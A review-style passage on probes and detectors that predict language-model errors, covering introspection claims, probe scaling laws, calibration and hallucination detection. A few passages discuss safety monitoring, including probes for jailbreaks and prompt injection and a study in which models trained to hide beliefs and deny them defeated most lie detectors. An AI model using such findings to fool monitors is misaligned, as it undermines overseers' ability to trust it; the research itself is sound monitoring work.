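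A familiar name can also lead a model to give a wrong answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it responded that it could not confidently name one. Several of the "known" features from the Michael Jordan question were weakly active for Karpathy, and they suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, the model refused to answer. The features had apparently responded to the familiar name even though the model did not have the answer.

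A probe that relied on these features would make the same mistake and give the Karpathy question a high score. Neither study tested whether correctness probes rely on them. Ferrando and colleagues found a different feature, just before the answer, that separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732 in an older 2B Gemma chat model. It was also active on news reports that the cause of a fire was still under investigation, so it seems to track missing information in general more than fame.

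The fame of the names in a prompt might also explain some apparent successes at self-report. In one experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, a model received a false claim, such as that Rome is the capital of France, and had to predict a label for how strongly its hidden states favoured each answer. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on only the input vectors for two of the names, and these classifiers matched or beat the models' published results. They suspect that the classifiers rely on how often the names occur in text, but they did not test this directly.

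### Accuracy or consistency

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, separated accuracy from consistency. They added a linear layer to each of ten small open models and fine-tuned the models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. As with P(IK), training changed the model as well as the added layer, so the layer is not strictly a probe.

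The multiple-choice format makes both quantities exact. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. With M options and an entropy of H over them, consistency is

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly across the options and 1 if it puts all of it on one option. Suppose a model gives a wrong option 97% probability and three others, including the right one, 1% each. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

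Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the new scores had a correlation of 0.73 on topics held out from training. What they followed depended on the questions. These are the correlations for Qwen3.5-9B, which the researchers trained and tested separately on each subject:

| Subject | With accuracy | With consistency |
|---|---|---|
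| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On medical questions, the model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the chance level with four options, even though its accuracy on many questions was close to zero. It reliably picked the same wrong answer to each of these questions, and often predicted that it would be right.

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training data. The arithmetic test problems fell between kinds of problem the model had trained on, while the medical test covered separate fields such as ophthalmology. Further tests support this explanation. Models trained on arithmetic followed consistency when tested on science or medicine, and the further a question was from its nearest training examples, the more closely the scores followed consistency.

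The researchers liken a score that tracks consistency to a first-person view, in which the model reads out how concentrated its own beliefs are. A score that tracks accuracy is more like what an outside observer could learn from the model's record on similar questions. When the researchers moved the linear layer to the middle of the network, the scores still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy. The consistency signal therefore isn't just a copy of the final output probabilities.

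This is a good explanation for why Kossen and colleagues' semantic entropy probes transferred to new datasets better than correctness probes, since a probe can use consistency on any question but a record of past success only on similar ones. But consistency can't be the only cue in every probe. Tan and colleagues' answer probes caught many mistakes that the model repeated in all its samples, which a probe using consistency alone would have missed. Yax and colleagues tested only small models on multiple-choice questions and had them predict before answering, so their result may not carry over to answer probes.

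A model's judgement of its own answer can also mislead probes. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied cases in which a model endorsed a wrong answer or rejected a right one. Directions derived from correctness labels often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones. In all four models, which had up to 14 billion parameters, a direction for the model's own judgement transferred between maths and factual recall. The direction for actual correctness tended to rank wrong answers above right ones when applied to the other subject. A probe can therefore transfer well because it detects what the model believes, whether or not the belief is true.

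### Uncertainty features and incorrectness features

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked for the same distinction in individual features of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They sorted MMLU questions by whether the model was right and by the entropy of its answer probabilities, leaving out the middle half of the entropy range. Two comparisons then separated the features:

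- *Uncertainty features* are more active when the model is uncertain but right than when it is confident and right.
- *Incorrectness features* are more active when the model is confident but wrong than when it is confident and right.

Llama had 700 pure uncertainty features, 255 pure incorrectness features and 102 "confounded" features, which passed both comparisons.

The researchers then removed features by setting them to zero. Removing one uncertainty feature in Llama's last layer cut accuracy by 10.2 percentage points. Of the 137 incorrectness features they tested in Llama, 68% had almost no effect when removed. Removing 55 confounded features together raised Llama's accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and reduced its average entropy by 75%. In Gemma, removing 39 such features raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. The researchers had chosen these features because removing each one alone lowered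 entropy without hurting accuracy, though they measured the combined effect on separate questions.

Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and correctness are distinct inside the model, but their evidence for separate incorrectness features is weak. They tested thousands of features at a significance level of 0.05 without correcting for the number of tests, so chance could have produced many of the 255 they found. Only 7.5% of these features stayed in the same group when they split the questions at the median entropy instead, and classifiers that used the features predicted correctness at close to chance. False positives would explain these results and why removing the features had no effect.

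The confounded features were much better at predicting correctness. Three of them, from one middle layer of Llama, reached an AUROC of 0.787, slightly below the 0.805 for output entropy, which measures the uncertainty in the model's answer probabilities. So in this test, the features that best predicted mistakes were also signs of uncertainty.

### Privileged access and second-order computation

Singh and colleagues call a report introspection only if it involves both privileged access (information that the input does not reveal) and second-order computation (a representation of the model's own representations). They argue that privileged access isn't enough on its own because everything a language model does depends on its hidden states, including tasks that nobody calls introspection, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

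Accurate reports aren't enough to show self-knowledge either. Suppose tampering with a hidden state makes the vector longer, and long vectors directly raise the probability of the sentence "my activations were altered". The model would then report tampering correctly without representing its own state.

Singh and colleagues applied this argument to experiments by Jack Lindsey, who had added the activation pattern for a concept to Claude models and found that they sometimes detected it. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had matched Claude's results on the original test, often reported tampering in this condition too. When "manipulation through the prompt" was offered as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported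 no intervention, so the models may have detected only that something was unusual.

The best answer to doubts about privileged access comes from an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between products such as refrigerators according to random weights on five attributes, without stating the weights. When asked how much each attribute mattered, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices. For models without this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. Singh and colleagues accept that the design controls well for cues in the input, but argue that the models may have retrieved a stored fact about their preferences instead of monitoring a decision, which leaves second-order computation unproven.

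Other evidence on privileged access is mixed, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes. In one experiment it describes, a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour predicted it better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than other models' probabilities. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports more confidently that frontier models have privileged access to their own behaviour, though success on one task did not readily carry over to others.

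Singh and colleagues have no direct test for second-order computation, but they list three properties that would count as stronger evidence of it: a feature should generalise across the cases it supposedly represents, later processing should use it to control behaviour, and it should be distinguishable from the cue that triggers it. The known-entity features do well on the first two, since they work for players, films, cities and songs and they influence refusals. In the Karpathy example, however, they responded to a familiar name when the model didn't know the answer, which counts against them on the third. They are therefore better described as detectors of familiarity than of what the model knows.

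A probe needs neither condition to be useful. The probe makes the judgement, so the model doesn't need second-order computation or any representation of itself. For example, Patel and colleagues used their three features to decide which questions Llama should answer. Llama's accuracy rose from 62% to 81% when it answered only the 53% with the best scores. The gain was smaller at nearly full coverage, with 66.0% accuracy on 90% of the questions, compared with 63.7% on 91% when Llama could choose "I don't know".

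Privileged access matters mainly for deciding whether reading a model's hidden states is worth the effort. If question difficulty explains most of a probe's success, a predictor that never reads hidden states may do as well. Such a predictor can warn users about hard questions, but it is little help in choosing between two models when the same questions are hard for both. A record of past answers can still show where models differ. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the successes and failures of eight models, including which model gave each answer in the training data. It predicted whether their answers were correct with an AUROC 0.041 higher, on average, than predictors trained on one model each.

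## How probe accuracy and calibration change with model size

Most of the size comparisons so far involved only two or three models, often from different families or with different post-training. For a much larger test, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Yuchen Wu of the University of Washington and Jerry Wei of Anthropic trained probes on 20 base models from five families, using 32 to one million labelled examples. The main task was telling true statements from false ones. The other five were detecting sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), policy violations, plain harmful requests, harmful requests wrapped in a jailbreak prompt, and harmful requests planted in data that a model reads (prompt injection).

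These are truth probes because the models did not write the statements they were given, so the results are only indirect evidence of whether a model knows its own answer is right.

### The statements and the probes

The statements came from Wikidata5M, a database of facts. Each true statement is paired with a false one that differs only in the answer, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps". The false answer is always the true answer for somebody else. This design matters because classifiers can often predict the labels in safety data from wording alone. In 14 public datasets, a classifier that only counted words and word pairs had AUROCs between 0.70 and 1.00.

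The statements covered 37 relations, such as birthplaces, record labels and political parties, and the test relations did not appear in the training set. The researchers sampled subjects at every level of fame, so many of the facts were obscure. Spelling still provided some clues, as a classifier that used only the spelling of a statement reached AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.61 on two test relations, one of them people's given names.

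Wu and Wei compared two kinds of probe. The last-token probe is a logistic regression on one layer at the last token of the prompt. The CC++ probe, which Anthropic developed for monitoring its models, reads every layer at every token and scores a text by its highest smoothed token score. For Qwen2.5 7B, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and the CC++ probe has 100,352. The figures below are for the CC++ probe unless stated otherwise.

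### The size law

With a million labels, the probe error on Qwen2.5 fell from 0.18 for the 0.5B model to 0.056 for the 72B model. In terms of AUROC, this is a rise from 0.82 to 0.944. When the researchers plotted the logarithm of the error against the logarithm of the model's size, the seven models lay close to a straight line:

ln E = ln A − α ln N

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the predicted error for a model with one billion parameters, and α is the steepness of the line. The two end points already give a rough value for α. The models have 0.49 and 72.7 billion parameters, so

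α ≈ ln(0.18 / 0.056) / ln(72.7 / 0.49) = 1.17 / 5.00 = 0.23

A least-squares fit through all seven models gives 0.22, with A = 0.15. Taking the logarithms away leaves the size law:

E(N) = 0.15 N^(−0.22)

Each doubling of the model's size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86, and halving the error takes a model about 25 times larger. No model was more than 0.012 from the line. There was little sign of a minimum error that larger models could not get below. When the researchers fitted formulas that allowed for such a minimum, it was zero on five of the six tasks and no more than 0.002 on the other.

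Larger models also have more layers and longer hidden states. The number of layers doesn't explain the law, because in three pairs of models with the same number of layers but different sizes, the error fell on average by as much as the parameter counts predicted. The length of the hidden state is harder to rule out, because on the truth task it predicted the error across families slightly better than the parameter count did.

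The trend also appears in a method that trains no probe, so it isn't just a result of fitting more weights. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) reports that the accuracy of such a detector rose from 70.3% with Gemma 2 2B to 78.4% with Gemma 2 9B, and from 66.0% with Llama 2 7B to 70.2% with Llama 2 13B.

### Differences between families

Error fell with model size in every family, but at very different rates. The last column gives each family's estimated error at 8B parameters, based on its fitted line.

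| Family | Models tested | Each doubling multiplies the error by | Error at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Four, 0.8B to 9B | 0.76 | 0.057 |
| Gemma 4 | Four, 5B to 31B | 0.79 | 0.072 |
| Qwen2.5 | Seven, 0.5B to 72B | 0.86 | 0.094 |
| OLMo 3 | Two, 7B and 32B | 0.89 | 0.106 |
| Ministral 3 | Three, 3B to 14B | 0.93 | 0.086 |

An 8B model on the Qwen3.5 line has about the same error as the 72B model on the Qwen2.5 line. The changes between the two generations therefore reduced error about as much as a ninefold increase in size, so parameter count is a poor guide when comparing models from different families.

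The rates for OLMo 3 and Ministral 3 are uncertain because those families have so few sizes. To measure the effect of having few sizes, Wu and Wei refitted the law to groups of Qwen2.5 models adjacent in size. Pairs gave values of α from −0.08 to 0.57, where a negative value means the larger model had the higher error. Groups of three gave 0.10 to 0.28, and groups of four gave 0.17 to 0.25, close to the 0.22 for all seven models. A study that compares a 3B model with a 7B model can therefore easily miss a real trend or exaggerate it.

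For both kinds of probe, the error fell with model size in all 30 combinations of six tasks and five model families. With the CC++ probe, it fell most slowly on policy violations in Gemma 4, where α was 0.04.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so it is unclear whether to measure their size by total parameters or by those used per token. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B has about 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. Its last-token probe had an error of 0.044, while the trend line for ordinary Qwen3.5 models gives 0.028 at 35 billion parameters and 0.089 at 3 billion. The error for Gemma 4's mixture of experts also fell between the values expected for its two parameter counts, and both models' errors were closer to the value for total parameters.

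The trend persisted after post-training. Wu and Wei trained last-token probes on the instruction-following version of every Qwen2.5 model, using up to 100,000 labels. The error was lower than for the base model at every size, and α was 0.30, compared with 0.27 for the base models. In OLMo 3, most of the gain came in the first stage of post-training, in which the model imitates example answers. By contrast, training to reason at length lowered the AUROC of probes that predict a model's own success on maths problems, which, unlike recognising a true statement, depends on what the model goes on to write.

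### How many labels a probe needs

The size law gives E(N), the error that a probe reaches with plenty of labels. A second law describes how quickly the error falls towards E(N) as labels are added. With no labels, the probe performs at chance, so its error is 0.5.

For each model, the researchers estimated the number of labels that takes the probe half of the way. It was about 8,200 for Qwen2.5 0.5B and only 240 for the 72B model. Across the seven models, this number fell roughly in proportion to the square root of the model's size, which gives

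half-way point = 3,400 / √N

With D labels, the share of the distance still left to cover is the half-way point divided by the sum of the half-way point and D. Putting the two together gives the label law:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

Take 1,000 labels. For the 7B model, which has 7.6 billion parameters, the size law gives E(N) = 0.096, and √N is 2.76. The share left to cover is 3,400 / (3,400 + 2,760) = 0.55, so

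E = 0.096 + 0.404 × 0.55 = 0.32

For the 72B model, E(N) is 0.058 and √N is 8.53. The share left is 3,400 / (3,400 + 8,530) = 0.285, so

E = 0.058 + 0.442 × 0.285 = 0.18

Both figures are estimates from the formula, and the real difference was larger. The 72B model's measured error had already dropped to 0.15 with about 790 labels. The 7B model needed about 2,100 labels to get halfway, compared with the formula's estimate of about 1,200. Across all 70 combinations of model and label count, the formula was typically off by 0.030 and at most by 0.115.

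The square root is also only a compromise between model families. When the researchers fitted the exponent of N separately for each family, it ranged from 0.11 for Ministral 3 to 0.64 for Qwen3.5. Larger models need fewer labels in all five families, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found for question-only probes, but the size of the reduction varies.

Probes on larger models needed fewer labels even though they have more weights to learn. The last-token probe has 896 weights for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 8,192 for the 72B model, but its half-way point fell from about 1,800 labels to 15. This is probably because true and false statements are further apart in the larger model's hidden states, relative to other variation there, so a few examples are enough to find the direction between them.

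The best probe also depends on the number of labels. With 32 labels on the 72B model, the last-token probe's AUROC was 0.28 higher than the CC++ probe's. The CC++ probe overtook the last-token probe at 10,000 labels for the three largest Qwen2.5 models and at about 32,000 for the four smaller ones.

### Predicting the next larger model

The size law is useful if it can predict from small models how well a probe will work on a larger one. Wu and Wei fitted it to at least the three smallest models in a family and predicted the probe error of the next size up, on all six tasks. Of the 72 predictions, 72% were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. When they instead extended a straight line through the two largest models in the fit, without taking the logarithm of the error, 54% were within 0.02. The law predicted better when fitted to more models. On Qwen2.5, 7 of 12 predictions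 were within 0.02 when it was fitted to three sizes, and 10 of 12 when it was fitted to six.

A margin of 0.02 is generous when the error is about 0.06 and neighbouring sizes don't differ much. Assuming that the next model will be no better than the last is therefore a reasonable guess, with a median relative error of 26%, compared with 19% for the law.

The law's advantage is clearer when predicting for much larger models. From only the Qwen2.5 models up to 3B, it predicted the errors at 32B and 72B to within 0.02 in 68% of cases, while assuming no improvement did so in 23%. The law was less accurate with few labels. Across whole learning curves, 47% of its predictions for the next size up were within 0.02.

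These predictions can help a team decide whether to label more examples or monitor a larger model. In one example, the team has up to 10,000 labels for each Qwen2.5 model up to 7B and wants a probe error of 0.13. The laws predict that this would take 14,900 labels on the 7B model or 7,230 on the 14B model. If compute is measured as the number of parameters multiplied by the number of labels, the larger model needs slightly less. In 45 cases where one option needed at least twice as much compute as the other, the laws correctly predicted which needed less 73% of the time. The comparison leaves out the price of the labels, and including it would often favour the larger model.

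### More knowledge or easier reading

Probe error on factual statements can fall as models grow because a larger model knows more of the facts or because it represents what it knows in a form that a probe can read more easily. The size law combines both effects.

A simple calculation shows how much knowledge alone could explain. Suppose a model knows a share k of the facts, and that an ideal probe gives known true statements a high score, known false statements a low score, and all unknown statements the same score in between. When the probe compares a true statement with a false one, it ranks them correctly if the model knows either of them. If the model knows neither, the probe has to guess, and it is wrong half of the time. The error is therefore

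E = (1 − k)² / 2

An error of 0.18 corresponds to k = 0.40, and an error of 0.056 to k = 0.67. The whole improvement from 0.5B to 72B could come from the larger model knowing 67% of the facts instead of 40%, with no change in how readable those facts are. Real probes are not ideal, so these percentages are only illustrative, but an increase in knowledge of that size is plausible.

Wu and Wei did not directly control for larger models knowing more facts. Their sycophancy task comes closest, because it uses only facts that the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5 0.5B had judged correctly, answering yes to the true statement and no to the false one. If even the smallest model knows these facts, growing knowledge can't explain much of the drop in error as models get larger. Yet the error fell faster than on the truth task, with α at 0.41 instead of 0.22.

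The filter was too weak to make that good evidence for easier reading. About 12% of pairs passed (71,708 of roughly 576,000), and a judge that ignored the statements and said yes at random 85% of the time would pass about as many. Many of the remaining facts may therefore be ones that the larger models knew and the small model did not. The task was also different, since the probe had to detect whether an assistant was agreeing with a false claim.

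Comparing the two probes gives better evidence. With a million labels, the CC++ probe's AUROC was 0.08 higher than the last-token probe's on Qwen2.5 0.5B, but less than 0.005 higher on the 32B and 72B models. The small model's hidden states therefore contained information about truth that the last-token probe could not extract, whereas in the large models that information was available at a single token in a single layer. Part of the last-token probe's improvement with size must come from the information being easier to extract.

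The choice of layer had a similar effect. Reading the best layer instead of the last one reduced the simple probe's error by 0.084 in the 0.5B model and by 0.018 in the 72B model. A study that reads only the last layer will therefore overstate how much probe error falls as model size increases.

Another way to separate the two explanations is to use facts that every model knows. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the truth probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 with classifiers that saw only the wording. One test used a probe trained on statements that one number is larger than another to classify statements that one number is smaller than another. A classifier that uses only the wording gets every answer wrong, because replacing "larger" with "smaller" reverses the truth. The probe on a 13B model was 7% accurate, so it had apparently learned something close to the order of the numbers.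 The probe on a 70B model was 55% accurate.

Comparing two numbers is easy for both models, so this difference more likely reflects how they represent truth than what they know. But 55% is still close to guessing, and the two models did not differ on an easier test. In that test, probes trained on both kinds of comparison were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations at both sizes, compared with 49% for the wording alone.

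*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, using only questions that each model could answer correctly. All four detected prompted lies better in more capable models. However, on 27B models trained to hold hidden beliefs and deny them, the median balanced accuracy of the three detectors that used activations or output probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers, so guessing would score 0.50.

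What a model knows and how easily a probe can read it may also be hard to separate, even in principle. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared a full linear probe with one restricted to a single direction in the hidden states of small models. The more facts a model was unable to produce, the further the single-direction probe fell behind the full one. A model that knows a set of facts well seems to represent their truth more simply, so learning more facts could itself make their truth easier for a probe to read.

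Training has a similar effect to size. Wu and Wei also probed OLMo 3 7B at several points during its pretraining, which changes neither the number of parameters nor the length of the hidden state. The last-token probe's error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage and 0.111 in the finished base model. The longer vectors that larger models give the probe therefore can't be the only reason error falls. Training could improve both what the model knows and how easily the probe can read it, so this result doesn't separate the two.

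The evidence supports a real gain in readability, but it doesn't show how much of the size law that gain explains. The law also provides little information about a model's own errors, because Wu and Wei used the same statements for every model, and larger models make different mistakes from smaller ones.

### Calibration

Wu and Wei measured only how well probes rank statements, not how well the probes are calibrated. The little evidence on how calibration changes with model size shows no clear trend.

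The most favourable figures are the Brier scores from *What Am I Missing?*, 0.157 for Qwen3 1.7B and 0.121 for the 14B model. The researchers describe this as a linear improvement with size. But the table in their appendix, which is supposed to give the full results, has different numbers:

| Model | Brier score | ECE | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.197 | 0.103 | 0.247 |
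| Qwen3 4B | 0.209 | 0.157 | 0.237 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.195 | 0.154 | 0.331 |

In this table, the 14B model's probe is the best at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the Brier score barely changes and the ECE gets worse. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, so the claimed improvement in calibration is unreliable.

The table doesn't prove that calibration gets worse with size either. The training examples came from only 130 problems (100 from GSM8K, 15 from MATH and 15 from a general reasoning test). These yielded 1,533 examples for the 4B model but only 556 for the 14B model. The 14B probe also fitted its validation data worst, explaining 55% of the variation in success rates, compared with 80% for each of the other two.

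*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports better-calibrated probes, again with no benefit from model size. The ECE was 0.014 for a 4B model and 0.024 for an 8B model, a difference within the variation between training runs, and the AUROC was 0.81 for both. Rescaling the scores reduced the ECE to 0.010 for the 4B model and 0.009 for the 8B model. With a different training loss, the 8B model's probe was slightly better calibrated even before rescaling.

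*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes probes trained on 11,835 forecasts from each of two GLM models to predict whether a forecast will prove correct. The probe mainly improved calibration for the smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, but improved both ranking and calibration for the larger one, GLM-4.5-Air. The two models belong to different generations, so size may not explain the difference.

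Probes can also predict what a model will do, such as which option it will choose after reasoning or whether it will decline to answer. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained such probes on the last token of the prompt in Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Probes on larger models were consistently more accurate.

Because some scores were unreliable, they used separate data to set a cut-off above which predictions were right at least 90% of the time, and ignored the rest. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts on which the probe's score was high enough to predict a refusal ranged from 15% to 83% across datasets. They did not report whether this share increased with model size. Probes predicting whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong performed close to chance. Their size trend is therefore about predicting behaviour, and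 it doesn't show that probes on larger models better estimate the probability that an answer is right.

Model size may have little effect on a probe's calibration on data similar to its training set, because training a logistic probe pushes its probabilities towards the frequencies in that set, whichever model the hidden states come from. With enough labels, a probe on a small model can therefore be well calibrated even if it ranks examples poorly. With few labels, a probe on a larger model can overfit more easily because it has more weights, and this can make it overconfident.

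Model size might matter more when a probe is applied to a new subject, since a larger model could represent correctness in a way that depends less on the topic. So far there is little sign that greater size fixes calibration across subjects. In the question-only tests, even the probe on Llama 3.3 70B needed a new cut-off when it was applied to arithmetic instead of trivia.

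## Whether the mistakes of larger models are harder to detect

Truth probes improve with model size, but a detector used in practice has to find a particular model's own mistakes. A larger model no longer makes many of the easier mistakes, so those that remain could be harder to detect.

A *hallucination detector* is any method that scores text by how likely it is to contain a hallucination. Sentence-level detectors give one score to a finished sentence or answer, while token-level detectors score every token as the model writes it. For "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1868", a sentence-level detector can only flag the whole sentence. A token-level detector can flag the year, which should be 1867, and stop the model before it builds on the mistake. But it has to score each token without using the text that follows.

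### Models trained on a knowledge graph

When an ordinary model gets a fact wrong, it is hard to tell whether the training text lacked the fact or the model failed to learn it. Hron, Culp and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, 2024) removed this uncertainty by training models from scratch on a database of facts. Each fact had a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "has track" and a song title. The researchers gave a model the subject and relation and let it complete the object. They counted the answer as a hallucination if the training data did not list that object for the pair.

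The five models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters. Larger models hallucinated less, but models of any given size hallucinated more when they had more facts to learn. With the smallest training set, about 6.5 million facts, the largest and longest-trained model still hallucinated on about 5% of the facts it had seen. Reaching that rate required a model roughly ten times larger than standard scaling laws recommended for that much data. On facts outside the training data, every model was wrong at least half of the time.

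The researchers then trained a separate set of detectors for each model, using five sampled answers to every question about the model's training facts. In the sentence task, a detector received the whole fact and classified the object as hallucinated or not. In the token task, it used the hidden state at each token of the object to identify the first token that ruled out a correct answer. One type of detector added a new output layer to the frozen model, which amounts to a linear probe. The other type retrained all of the model's weights and did better.

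The detectors' accuracy generally rose with the size of the model they were judging, but the researchers put more trust in the *precision-recall curve*. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations, and recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags. The curve shows precision at every level of recall. The area under it, which is 1 for a perfect detector, fell as models grew. Hron and colleagues concluded that larger models hallucinate less but that their remaining hallucinations are harder to detect.

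### How the share of errors affects precision

Hron and colleagues were right to distrust accuracy, because if only 5% of answers are hallucinations, a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate. The area under the precision-recall curve also depends on the proportion of hallucinations, although they preferred it because, according to one of their captions, it does not. A detector that scores answers at random has a precision equal to the share of hallucinations at every cut-off, so its area is 0.50 when half the answers are wrong and 0.05 when 5% are.

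The same problem affects good detectors. If a share s of the answers is wrong, and a detector flags a share r of the wrong answers and a share f of the right ones, then

precision = r s / [r s + f (1 − s)]

Suppose a detector catches 80% of errors and raises false alarms on 10% of correct answers. If 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 400 wrong answers and 50 right ones, so its precision is 400/450, or 89%. If only 50 of the 1,000 are wrong, it flags 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so its precision is 40/135, or 30%.

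| Share of answers that are wrong | Detector's accuracy | Detector's precision | Area for a random detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 89% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 88% | 67% | 0.20 |
| 5% | 89.5% | 30% | 0.05 |

The detector is equally good in all three rows, but its accuracy rises and its precision falls. Hron and colleagues found the same two trends, which could have appeared even if larger models' hallucinations were no harder to recognise.

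Balanced test sets, with the same share of hallucinations for every model, would have avoided this problem, but the researchers did not use them. In their limitations section, they write that the imbalance strongly affected the detectors and that they did not try to adjust for it. They also don't report AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of errors. The imbalance affected training too, since a detector for a model that is rarely wrong has fewer hallucinations to learn from. Their conclusion may still be true, but the falling area is weak evidence for it.

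The same caution applies to other studies that report this area. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) tested a detector that looks for inconsistencies about key facts. For a 3.8B Phi-3 model, the area was 0.69 on one set of questions and 0.63 on another. Random scoring would give an area equal to the share of outputs that were hallucinations, which was 65% on the first set and 49% on the second. The detector therefore beat random scoring by 0.04 on the first set and by 0.14 on the second.

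Low precision is still a problem for users, whatever causes it. When the model is wrong 5% of the time, 95 of the 135 warnings in the example are false alarms, and people may learn to ignore the warnings.

### Made-up names and dates in long answers

A fairer test compares AUROCs on the models' own mistakes. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* for long answers, which can mix dozens of true and false details. They asked models for as many specifics as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date, number and citation and labeled it as supported or not. If Claude could not verify a detail, they counted it as a hallucination.

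The linear probe reads each token's hidden state at 95% of the network's depth and estimates the chance that the token belongs to a hallucination. The score of a name or date is the highest score among its tokens. Training gradually gives more weight to that highest score, because often only part of a phrase is wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". A second version also fine-tunes LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons to the model, so it isn't strictly a probe.

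The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B first and Llama 3.3 70B second, each calculated on that model's own answers. To measure semantic entropy in long answers, the researchers sampled ten continuations starting just before each name or date.

| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.719 → 0.714 | 0.854 → 0.867 | 0.894 → 0.905 |
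| LongFact++ (long answers) | 0.708 → 0.676 | 0.868 → 0.894 | 0.904 → 0.927 |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.654 → 0.604 | 0.856 → 0.873 | 0.896 → 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | 0.910 → 0.810 | 0.918 → 0.948 | 0.965 → 0.983 |
| MATH | 0.852 → 0.793 | 0.845 → 0.864 | 0.885 → 0.875 |

The linear probe did better on the larger model in all five tests, while semantic entropy did worse in all five. The biggest drop was on TriviaQA, where the researchers balanced right and wrong answers, so a change in the error rate can't explain it. Tan and colleagues found that larger models more often repeat the same wrong answer, which is a likely reason for the drop. Whether errors get harder to detect with size therefore depends on the method. However, this comparison covers only one pair of models, and they come from different Llama releases, so they may differ in post-training as well as size.

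Obeso and colleagues also used the fine-tuned version to have each of five models judge the others' answers. AUROCs were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those for a model's own answers, so most of the signal was not specific to the model that wrote the text. Detectors built on larger models did better whichever model wrote the answers, though they also had more trainable weights. Every detector did worse on text from larger models than from smaller ones.

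That last result is the best evidence for Hron and colleagues' conclusion, because it comes from a fixed detector and doesn't depend on the share of errors. Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models mention true facts that a smaller detector hasn't learned and so can't tell from inventions. Labelling mistakes could also lower the detector's score on larger models. In a check with known errors, the labelling process wrongly flagged 15.8% of the correct details and missed 19.4% of the false ones. If larger models mention more obscure facts, Claude may fail to verify more of them, and the detector would then be marked wrong for correctly classifying them as true.

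A detector needs less knowledge of its own when it can check the text against a source. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) had small models read a source document and another model's answer, and trained classifiers on features of the text and the reader's activations. With Gemma 2 9B as the reader, the AUROC was 0.840 for answers by Llama 2 7B, 0.843 for the 13B model, 0.828 for the 70B model and 0.849 for GPT-4. The reader's size also made little difference, as seven readers from 0.5B to 9B all scored between 0.814 and 0.837. These results support the idea that missing knowledge makes larger models' text harder to judge, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

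A probe's performance also depends on the length of the answers it was trained on. Probes trained on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, and adding more short examples did not close the gap. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on short ones.

Even the best of these detectors makes many mistakes. On LongFact, the fine-tuned version caught 68% of the 8B model's hallucinations and 72% of the 70B model's, while wrongly flagging 10% of the true details. In another test, the researchers stopped Llama 3.3 70B and replaced its reply with "I don't know" whenever a token's score passed 0.5. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, this cut wrong answers from about 55 per 100 questions to 9, but it also cut right answers from 21 to 10.

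### Whether one mistake leads to the next

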